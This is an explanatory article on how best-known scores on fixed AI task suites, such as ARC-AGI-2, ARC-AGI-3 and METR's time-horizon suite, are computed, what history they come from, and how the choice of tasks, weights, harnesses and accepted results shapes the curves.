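# Best-known scores on fixed task suites as a measure of AI progress

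## What a best-known score is and where the idea came from

A best-known score is the highest result that any single AI system has reached on a fixed set of tasks by a given date. Researchers, AI companies, journalists and forecasters plot these scores over time, and many claims about the pace of AI rest on the resulting curves. The method predates today's AI systems. Physicists plotted the energies of particle accelerators this way in the 1950s, and speech researchers later did the same with error rates.

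### One series in numbers

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation, a US non-profit, released in March 2025. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, the grids range from 1x1 to 30x30 cells in ten colours, and the tasks are meant to be unique, easy for humans and hard for AI. The collection's predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, had proved vulnerable to brute-force search. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the whole series.

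Scores at the launch were close to zero: eWeek listed 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0%. The table gives selected results from then to November 2026, including two that did not change the best-known score.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Best-known score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
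| December 2025 | Poetiq's program, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 94.2% | 95.0% |
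| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 95.8% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores from June 2026 onwards in a table with no column for verification. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives the general rule that the foundation itself runs and verifies results on the "semi-private" tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while all other results are self-reported. The foundation has therefore very probably confirmed the 95.0% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, since the foundation's own table has the same figure. Google said that ARC Prize had verified the 84.6%, and the foundation said that it had verified the 54%. It began certifying scores because companies use different data and prompts to produce their own figures, which, it said, "prevents an apples‑to‑apples comparison".

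A **task suite** is the fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that people use to compare all systems. The name "ARC-AGI-2" covers four sets: 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one private. The scores above are from the semi-private set, which is called that because ARC Prize keeps the tasks unpublished but has to send them to companies' servers to test their models. A score on the public evaluation set would be a score on a different suite, even though both sets are called ARC-AGI-2.

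Each score belongs to a **system**, meaning a model together with the software around it, its settings and its budget. In December 2025, the best score differed widely between kinds of system. ARC Prize (2025) gave 37.6%, at $2.20 per task, as the top verified score of a commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The 54% came from a program that the start-up Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, a model that on its own had not scored higher than Opus. The winner of the foundation's public competition, which tightly limits entrants' computing, had reached 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task.

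A model's **harness** is the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and submits its answers. ARC-AGI-3, the next suite in the series, puts systems into small interactive environments with no instructions, so memory matters a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. With the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. A curve labelled only "GPT-6 Astra" could therefore show either score. The harness may not account for the whole gap, because the reasoning setting also differed, but the higher score came from the lower setting ("high" rather than "max").

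### The running maximum

Suppose that each accepted result *i* has a score *s_i* and a date *t_i*. The best-known score on date *t* is then

F(t) = max { s_i : t_i ≤ t },

the largest score among accepted systems dated *t* or earlier. Mathematicians call F a running maximum. Its graph over time is the **frontier series**, and a result that raises it is a **record**. Where a lower number is better, as with error rates, the same definition works with the minimum.

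The graph of F rises in steps. F stood at 92.5% from 9 July 2026 and did not change when Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on 24 July or when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0% on 1 September. On 2 September it rose to 95.0%, where it stayed for eleven weeks while four systems scored between 93% and 95%. Many published charts instead join the records with sloping lines. A line from the July record to the September one passes through about 93.5% on 1 August, a score that no system in the table had reached by then.

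The best-known score *F* cannot fall as *t* advances, because the set of results dated *t* or earlier only grows, and adding results to a set cannot lower its maximum. A weak new model does not change *F*, and neither does the withdrawal of an old model, whose results still count. *F* drops only if someone removes or rescores a past result, which changes its past values as well as the present one.

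Unlike a best-known score, an average can fall when a new result is added. As of 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's table had 38 scores on ARC-AGI-2 since 9 June, with a high of 95.8% and a median of 70.0%. Of the 37 results after the first, three were records. The most recent result, 49.3% from a small Thinking Machines model named Inkling 2 Mini, lowered the median from 72.9% to 70.0% and left the best-known score unchanged. Results below the top score affect the median but not the maximum, so the median depends more on which models companies happen to release and ARC Prize happens to test.

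F also doesn't describe what most people get when they use AI. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 as a family of three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, with a single score of 92.5%. Three weeks later a version of Luna got its own row, at 59.6%. Someone using Luna that summer had a system that scored about 33 points below the same company's best, not counting any difference in settings or budget. The best-known score shows whether any tested system could do the tasks yet. That is often the right thing to measure for research or safety, where a single capable system can matter, but usually the wrong one for estimating effects on ordinary work.

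At any given time, F is the score of a single system. Combining the results of several test-takers gives a different quantity, a per-task envelope, which counts a task as solved if any of them solved it. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, states that two people who took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. The best single score was therefore 98%, and the per-task envelope was 100%. The human figure of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is similar. It means that each task was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it, not that anyone solved every task.

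Gains near the top of the scale are small. With 120 tasks, 95.0% is 114 tasks and 95.8% is 115, so the November record amounts to one more puzzle. A suite is **saturated** when top systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 has reached this point, with ten systems in the table sharing a score of 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2 the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so that suite still separates them slightly, but whoever keeps the series will soon need harder tasks to continue it. Companies use the term more loosely. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "saturating" ARC-AGI-3 with its 99.9%. In November, systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were clustered above 96% on that suite, but others released that autumn scored under 11% and had plenty of room to improve.

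### Where the idea came from

Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked at the Hudson Institute think tank in the 1960s, made curves of this kind a standard tool of technological forecasting. He set out the method in his book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). Forecasters already knew that a single technology tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then barely at all as it nears a physical limit. Ayres took a measure that several technologies shared, such as the top speed of vehicles or the efficiency of engines, plotted the S-curve of each, and drew one smooth line touching them all from above, called the envelope curve. This curve could keep rising even as each technology under it levelled off.

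Particle accelerators were the favourite example. M. Stanley Livingston, who had built early cyclotrons, pointed out in the 1950s that the highest beam energy had grown about tenfold every six years, although each type of machine had levelled off. A forecaster in 1940 who looked only at the cyclotron would have predicted a halt. The envelope, which tracked the highest energy across all types of machine, gave a better forecast, but only because physicists kept inventing new machines, which the past trend did not guarantee. Curves of AI scores have the same weakness, but also the same strength, because they can continue through changes of method that no one needs to foresee in detail.

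The practice of keeping a public list of records came from optimisation and mathematics. In 1991 Gerhard Reinelt published TSPLIB, a library of travelling-salesman problems (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities), and researchers have since listed the best-known tour length for each problem. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved that the shortest possible tour for the largest problem, which has 85,900 cities, has length 142,382,641. Anyone who has the tour can check its length by adding up the distances, whereas checking an AI test score requires access to the system and often to hidden tasks. AI scores also lack an equivalent proof that no better result is possible. The nominal ceiling on a suite of puzzles is 100%, but a faulty task can make the real one lower.

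The shared test came from speech recognition. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to require the groups it funded to train their systems on the same data and take the same test. The government's standards institute (now NIST) scored the systems on recordings the groups had not heard. NIST later put two decades of word error rates on one chart, with a separate line for each kind of speech, such as read sentences, news broadcasts and telephone calls. By the time one line flattened near the bottom, a line for a harder kind of speech had usually started above it.

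Computer vision followed with the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network brought it down to about 16%, and by 2017, the contest's last year, it was 2.3%. The 2012 drop did much to turn the field towards deep learning. Everyone could see it at once because the images and the scoring had stayed the same.

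These charts covered one field each. In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group in San Francisco, tried to cover AI as a whole. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser collected published results on dozens of tasks, from Atari games to reading comprehension, in an open notebook of data and code. They plotted the results by date, marked human performance where they had a figure for it, and asked outsiders to send in what was missing. The papers had to be read mostly by hand, and new ones were soon coming out faster than a few people could follow.

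Papers with Code, a website that Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started in 2018, handed that work to volunteers, who entered scores from papers into thousands of leaderboards. For each leaderboard, the site drew a line through the successive records. The two founders joined Facebook's AI group at the end of 2019, and for several years "state of the art" in practice meant the top row of one of the site's tables. But the site listed scores as the papers reported them, under whatever test conditions the researchers had chosen. In July 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, shut the site down and redirected its address to GitHub. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened a page of trending papers in its place, which ranked papers by attention and did not continue the record series. Copies of the old data survive. By the time the site closed, much of the tracking had passed to organisations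 that run the tests themselves, such as ARC Prize. These organisations keep far fewer records, but the records are easier to compare.

### The choices behind a curve

Anyone who draws such a curve first has to choose the tasks, and that choice can determine how much progress the curve shows. Between June and November 2026, the best score in ARC Prize's table stayed at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and rose by 6.6 points on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 it rose from 7.78% in July to 100% by November, although the systems were largely the same across all three suites.

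Anyone who draws a curve of best-known scores must also decide whose measurements to trust, which harnesses to admit, what date to give a result, and how much a run may cost. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limit the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Both of Astra's runs cost more, so a curve that strictly followed the limit would leave them out.

Taking the maximum requires judgment, because someone has to decide whether a lead of one task in 120 is progress or luck. When the top systems all score close to the highest possible mark, the series must either end or continue with other tasks, and the switch can change the shape of the curve. Errors also come to light after publication, and whoever maintains the series must decide how to revise past scores.

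The speed of progress also depends on the unit. The best-known score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 81.6 points in the nine months to February 2026 and by 11.2 points in the next nine, which looks like a collapse in speed. Over the same two periods, the share of the test that the best system failed shrank by a factor of 6.3 and then by a factor of 3.7, which looks like a moderate slowdown. A forecast depends on the same choice of unit and on an assumption about the shape of the trend. The last decision is how much to claim about ability outside the suite. The scores alone cannot show whether a system that solves 115 of 120 grid puzzles is good at anything an employer would pay for.

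## Choosing the tasks, and how far the choice decides the result

A task suite is a sample from a larger population of tasks, and its builders must first choose that population. METR, a US non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, chose software and research work. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the original suite of 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking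 out which of four file names is a shell script.

Other designers choose tasks because current models fail them. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two question sets, filtered their questions against the best language models of the time. Scores on such a suite start low by design, which makes AI look worse relative to people than it would on an unfiltered set. Some of the early rise in scores may also come from new models not sharing the specific weaknesses of the old ones.

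The tasks also need a wide enough range of difficulty, because a suite registers progress only when systems can do some of its tasks but not all. METR's first tasks all took people a minute or more, and GPT-3 could do none of them. The researchers wrote the shorter SWAA tasks to extend the series back to GPT-2 in 2019. A gap in length remains between the longest SWAA tasks and most of HCAST, and METR can measure horizons in that range only roughly.

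Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it limits a suite to work that a program can check. Human graders can assess more kinds of work, though they sometimes disagree. When METR had people grade solutions to problems from one of its own code repositories, scores from the repository's maintainers had correlations of 88–91%, and scores from outside contractors only 50–60%. Partial credit also affects the result. METR converts each result to a pass or a fail, which gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about an hour. With partial credit, its horizon was nearly two hours. METR considers that figure too high, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than doing human-level work half the time.

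Finally, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Many suites contain families of near-identical tasks, such as making 3x3 and 5x5 crosswords. METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally.

### How METR computes a time horizon

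METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems, discards the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. METR had no usable human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it estimated them.

Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the results:

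p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *p* is the system's predicted chance of success. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each system. The first, *h*, is the 50% horizon, because when t = h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The second, *β*, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. It equals h divided by 2^(1.386/β), where h is the 50% horizon and 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. For METR's suite, β averages roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

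AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works for two hours. It also does not mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

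### A small example

Suppose that a suite has 20 tasks, four at each of five lengths, and that a system tries each task once.

| Human time | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The results are symmetrical around 16 minutes, so the fitted 50% horizon is exactly 16 minutes. The best-fitting β is 0.79, which puts the 80% horizon at 4.8 minutes. The next table shows the same system's results if the suite's builder drops the longest tasks or adds four tasks of 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours). All tasks have equal weight.

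| Suite | Plain score | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 tasks | 50% | 16.0 min | 4.8 min |
| Without the four 256-minute tasks | 63% | 17.5 min | 4.5 min |
| With four 17-hour tasks, none solved | 42% | 15.8 min | 4.9 min |
| With four 17-hour tasks, one solved | 46% | 21.8 min | 3.0 min |
| With four 17-hour tasks, two solved | 50% | 32.0 min | 1.8 min |

Adding tasks that are far too hard affects the horizon less than the plain percentage. Four hopeless tasks cut the plain score from 50% to 42% but hardly move the horizon, because the original curve already gave a less than 1% chance of success on 17-hour tasks. Unexpected successes have a much larger effect, with two among 24 tasks doubling the 50% horizon.

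The successes at 17 hours also cut the 80% horizon by more than half, although the system did no worse on any short task. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit those successes only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve falls below 80% at a shorter task length. Someone who plots 80% horizons could therefore record a decline after a real improvement.

METR's suite is larger, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading horizons lay in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post suggests that most of those six were cybersecurity contests. If so, a company could noticeably raise its model's horizon by training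 on one kind of problem, whether or not it meant to.

The same post makes a more general criticism. Its author ignored which tasks each model had solved, used only the overall percentages and the spread of task lengths, assumed a fixed slope of 0.7, and recovered much the same exponential trend. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since other curves produce it too. The employee attributed it to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. This answers the complaint about the curve, but it also means that the horizon is largely a percentage converted into minutes, and that the conversion depends on the spread of task lengths in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%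 and its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

### When the weights decide who leads

Task choice can also change which system holds the record. In this invented example, two systems take a suite with 60 coding tasks and 20 tasks of operating a computer by mouse and keyboard.

| System | Coding | Computer use | Every task equal | Square-root weights | Both groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
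| A | 80% | 40% | **70.0%** | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 67.5% | **66.3%** | **65.0%** |

A leads as long as coding has more than two-thirds of the total weight. If B came out after A, a chart that weights every task equally would show no progress at B's release, while a chart that weights the groups equally would show the record rising by five points. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking only when each system beats the other in at least one group.

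In the benchmarks of the late 2010s, changing the tasks often reversed the rankings. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and ranked the models again on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. The selections produced six different winners. They agreed much less on the places below first, and almost all of them disagreed with one another about the top three.

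The researchers found that the choice of tasks also affected rankings in other fields. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, rankings from single tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and a few of the correlations were negative. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, leaving out the path-finding task put the runner-up in first place. Leaving out ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists, gave first place to a model that had not been in the top three. Leaving out either of two text tasks did not change the leader.

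The result also depends on how the scores are combined. On Atari games, systems score orders of magnitude higher than a person in a few games, and those games dominate the mean. Researchers increasingly reported the median instead, but Dehghani and colleagues found that mean and median rank systems differently. They called the situation a lottery, because a method's reputation depends partly on whether the field happened to settle on tasks that suit it. Their models were often close in ability, so their results probably overstate how easily a clear leader would lose its place, though most records are set by narrow margins.

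In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated a multi-task benchmark as an election, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They distinguished cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal ones, which combine the rankings from each task. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting, applies to ordinal benchmarks. Under a few mild conditions, no method of combining rankings can both produce a consistent order and keep the order of two candidates independent of the other candidates.

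When a series of best-known scores is based on win rates or average ranks, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. For example, if A beats B on three of five tasks and B beats A on the other two, A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. A third model, C, is then added, and it comes last on the three tasks A wins and second, between B and A, on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, even though C won no tasks and has the worst average of the three. Best-known scores based on plain percentages don't have this problem, because one system's percentage doesn't depend on the others.

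Zhang and Hardt then measured two properties on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks: diversity, or how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and sensitivity, or how much the result moves after changes that should not matter. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. If every task ranks the models identically, reweighting the tasks cannot change the order, but any single task would give the same ranking as the whole suite. A broad suite is a better measure of general ability, but its leader depends more on how the tasks are weighted.

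*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for a way around the trade-off. It notes that Arrow's theorem assumes tasks could rank the models in any order. If the rankings on real tasks follow certain patterns, a stable overall order can exist, so a suite's builder could check for those patterns before combining the results.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests ways of shortening a suite to save money. It compares the ranking of systems on a subset of tasks with their ranking on the full suite, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Random subsets did fairly well on average, but the worst result on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, was −0.19. Choosing the tasks that best reproduced earlier rankings gave 0.99 on one benchmark but as low as 0.48 on another, where the chosen tasks fitted the earlier systems too closely. Choosing tasks of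 medium difficulty was the safest method, with a worst result of 0.56.

### How much horizons differ between fields

METR's original tasks were all in software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks from other sources. Most of these published only an overall percentage for each system, which is not enough to determine both *h* and *β*, so in those cases METR set *β* at 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

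OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a computer desktop, illustrates the calculation. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* puts the median human time at about 112 seconds and the best AI score at the time at a little over 40%. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, a score of 40% with β = 0.6 would put the horizon about 0.68 doublings below that, at roughly 70 seconds. People completed only about 73% of the tasks, so METR adjusts the task lengths upwards.

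METR estimated that the leading systems in the first half of 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter and growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which may explain part of the gap, but systems also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

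Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly than AI did on practice papers from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, with a doubling time of about 20 months compared with three. METR used a different method for driving, so driving's growth rate is easier to compare with those of other fields than its level is. None of the fields showed growth slower than exponential.

Some tasks have no meaningful horizon, because the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. Video questions failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. That figure means little, since answering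 a question about a long video often requires watching only a few moments of it. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and METR could not explain why.

METR acknowledged that these comparisons are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, the data on computer use came from very few sources, and none of the tasks covered management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark designers may also prefer fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster in all the fields measured. In September 2026, METR still expected horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon therefore describes one field, and labelling METR's series the horizon of "AI" generalises from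 software to other work.

### Objections to METR's tasks and human times

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, is the most detailed public criticism of the suite. It argues that the tasks are unlike real work and that models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. He found public solutions for eleven of them, and public tasks without solutions for ten more. Memorised answers would raise the horizon by an amount that depends on the length of the tasks whose solutions had leaked.

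METR withholds the content of most tasks to keep them out of training data, although this doesn't help with solutions that were already public. Kwa and colleagues also tested three models on a handful of recent problems from METR's private code, which no model could have seen. The models succeeded about as often as would be expected from the main suite results, given how long outside contractors took on the problems. With so few problems, the test could have detected only a large effect from memorised answers.

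Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited its engineers mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and it used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. He argues that so few people from one network can't support conclusions about software engineers in general. METR concedes that the individual times are noisy. When it reran the analysis with random errors added to every task length, its forecasts changed little, because errors independent of length mostly cancel out in the trend.

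Witkin's objection also covers systematic error, because a sample from one network could be wrong in the same direction throughout. In METR's own data on the private code problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A system with a two-hour horizon on that basis could have a horizon of only a few minutes when measured against an experienced insider. If the times were wrong by the same proportion at every task length, the doubling time would not change, so the objection weakens claims such as "AI can now do two-hour tasks" more than the estimated growth rate.

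Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. By his own account, though, METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate for the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full hourly rate for that time. If the average was four hours, a slower person who also succeeded would have to work four hours longer than the fastest to earn as much. METR thinks its payments distorted the results differently, by encouraging people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more promising task.

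People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and their success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. Counting only successes makes those tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people tend to drop out, so METR thinks it may be understating both the models' horizons and their growth. METR also computed a horizon of about an hour and a half for the people themselves, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR attributes this low figure to the incentives, but the figure is still a reason to be careful with any claim that a model has passed "human level" on this suite.

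### Checks a reader can run

Anyone with each system's result on each task can test how much a curve depends on the choice of tasks. The simplest check is to leave out one group of tasks at a time, recalculate every system's score, rebuild the frontier series, and see which system leads and how fast the series rises. In the coding and computer-use example, A leads without the computer-use tasks and B leads without the coding tasks, so the suite alone can't establish which system is better.

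The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. Suppose the system in the small example, with its horizon of 16 minutes, had a predecessor a year earlier with a horizon of about 4 minutes. The horizon doubled twice in that year, so the doubling time is six months. If the builder then adds the four 17-hour tasks, and the new system solves two of them while the old one solves none, the new system's horizon rises to 32 minutes and the old system's hardly changes. The horizon has now doubled three times in the year, so solving those two tasks cuts the doubling time to four months.

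A second check is to resample. METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family and runs within each task, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results shows how much depends on the particular tasks drawn. For the original suite, the doubling time was 207 days, with a range of 166 to 240. Estimates for single systems are far less certain. On METR's old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a range of 110 to 1,268. The doubling time is steadier because an unusually easy draw of tasks raises every system's horizon together. To judge which system leads, the useful figure is the share of resamples in which each comes first.

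*BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) is a free Python package, based on Zhang and Hardt's work, that measures the diversity and sensitivity of benchmarks with several tasks. For example, it tests whether adding weak models changes the order at the top. Many leaderboards publish only overall percentages, which are not enough to run most of these checks.

Resampling METR's suite only redraws tasks already in it, so it can't produce a driving task or a hospital shift. Testing how the choice of population affects the result requires a different suite, and the result can differ greatly even within one field. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that part of the gap arises because the human time estimates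 for the easiest bugs are too short.

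## Deciding which results count

Whoever keeps a frontier series needs rules for accepting results. Loose rules distort a maximum more than an average, because one inflated score among forty barely moves the average but can stand as the best-known score until another system beats it. But strict rules can leave out the most capable systems or admit them months late.

### Developers' scores and independent ones

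AI companies usually publish scores on the day they release a model, often before anyone else has tested it. A series that accepts these scores is quick to update and broad, but the companies choose which results to publish and which prompts and settings to use. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't report the prompts they used.

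Independent testers who publish every result avoid most of this bias. Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from 59 benchmarks on one scale, but its scores for 14 of them, mostly older suites such as MMLU and HellaSwag, still come from developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked their best results, and relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce the effect.

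ARC Prize restricts who can enter its verified leaderboard. A commercial model must come from a company whose model service has more than $10 million in monthly revenue, since such a company has customers to satisfy and less reason to tune a model to one benchmark. For open-source entries, the foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 points, because a much higher public score would suggest that the system had learned the published puzzles.

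Outside testers are not always fully independent. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Outside testers also have limited time and money. METR says its page of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as missing. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Claude Fable 5 still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A flat stretch in a series of verified results can therefore mean that nobody tested the new systems.

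### Unreleased models and dates

A company's strongest model may exist for months before the public can use it. Including such models gives an earlier picture of what AI can do, which matters for safety, and can change the measured pace of progress. However, outsiders can't check the results. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. As a compromise, ARC Prize tests some models before release and publishes the scores no later than 30 days after the public gets access.

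A result can be dated by the model's release or by the test. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but METR published its horizon for Gemini more than six weeks after its horizon for Opus. If Gemini's horizon had fallen between the old record and Opus's, it would have been a record by release date but not by test date. Release dates are better for measuring progress, since test dates partly reflect how busy the testers were. But a model's release date can be too early for the whole system, which includes the harness. A model released in January and run in a harness written in June is a June system. The fairest date is the first day people could have used all the parts together.

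### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes between actions, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps its private reasoning and condenses long conversations (compaction).

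| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

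The effort setting does not explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 36 points at "max" effort and by 45 at "high". Even at "none", it scored 34 points above the best Standard run.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other companies' scores because all the models used the same minimal interface, so a series that ranks companies needs that score. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, a setup closer to what a customer would get. A series meant to show whether any AI system can do these tasks at all should use that result.

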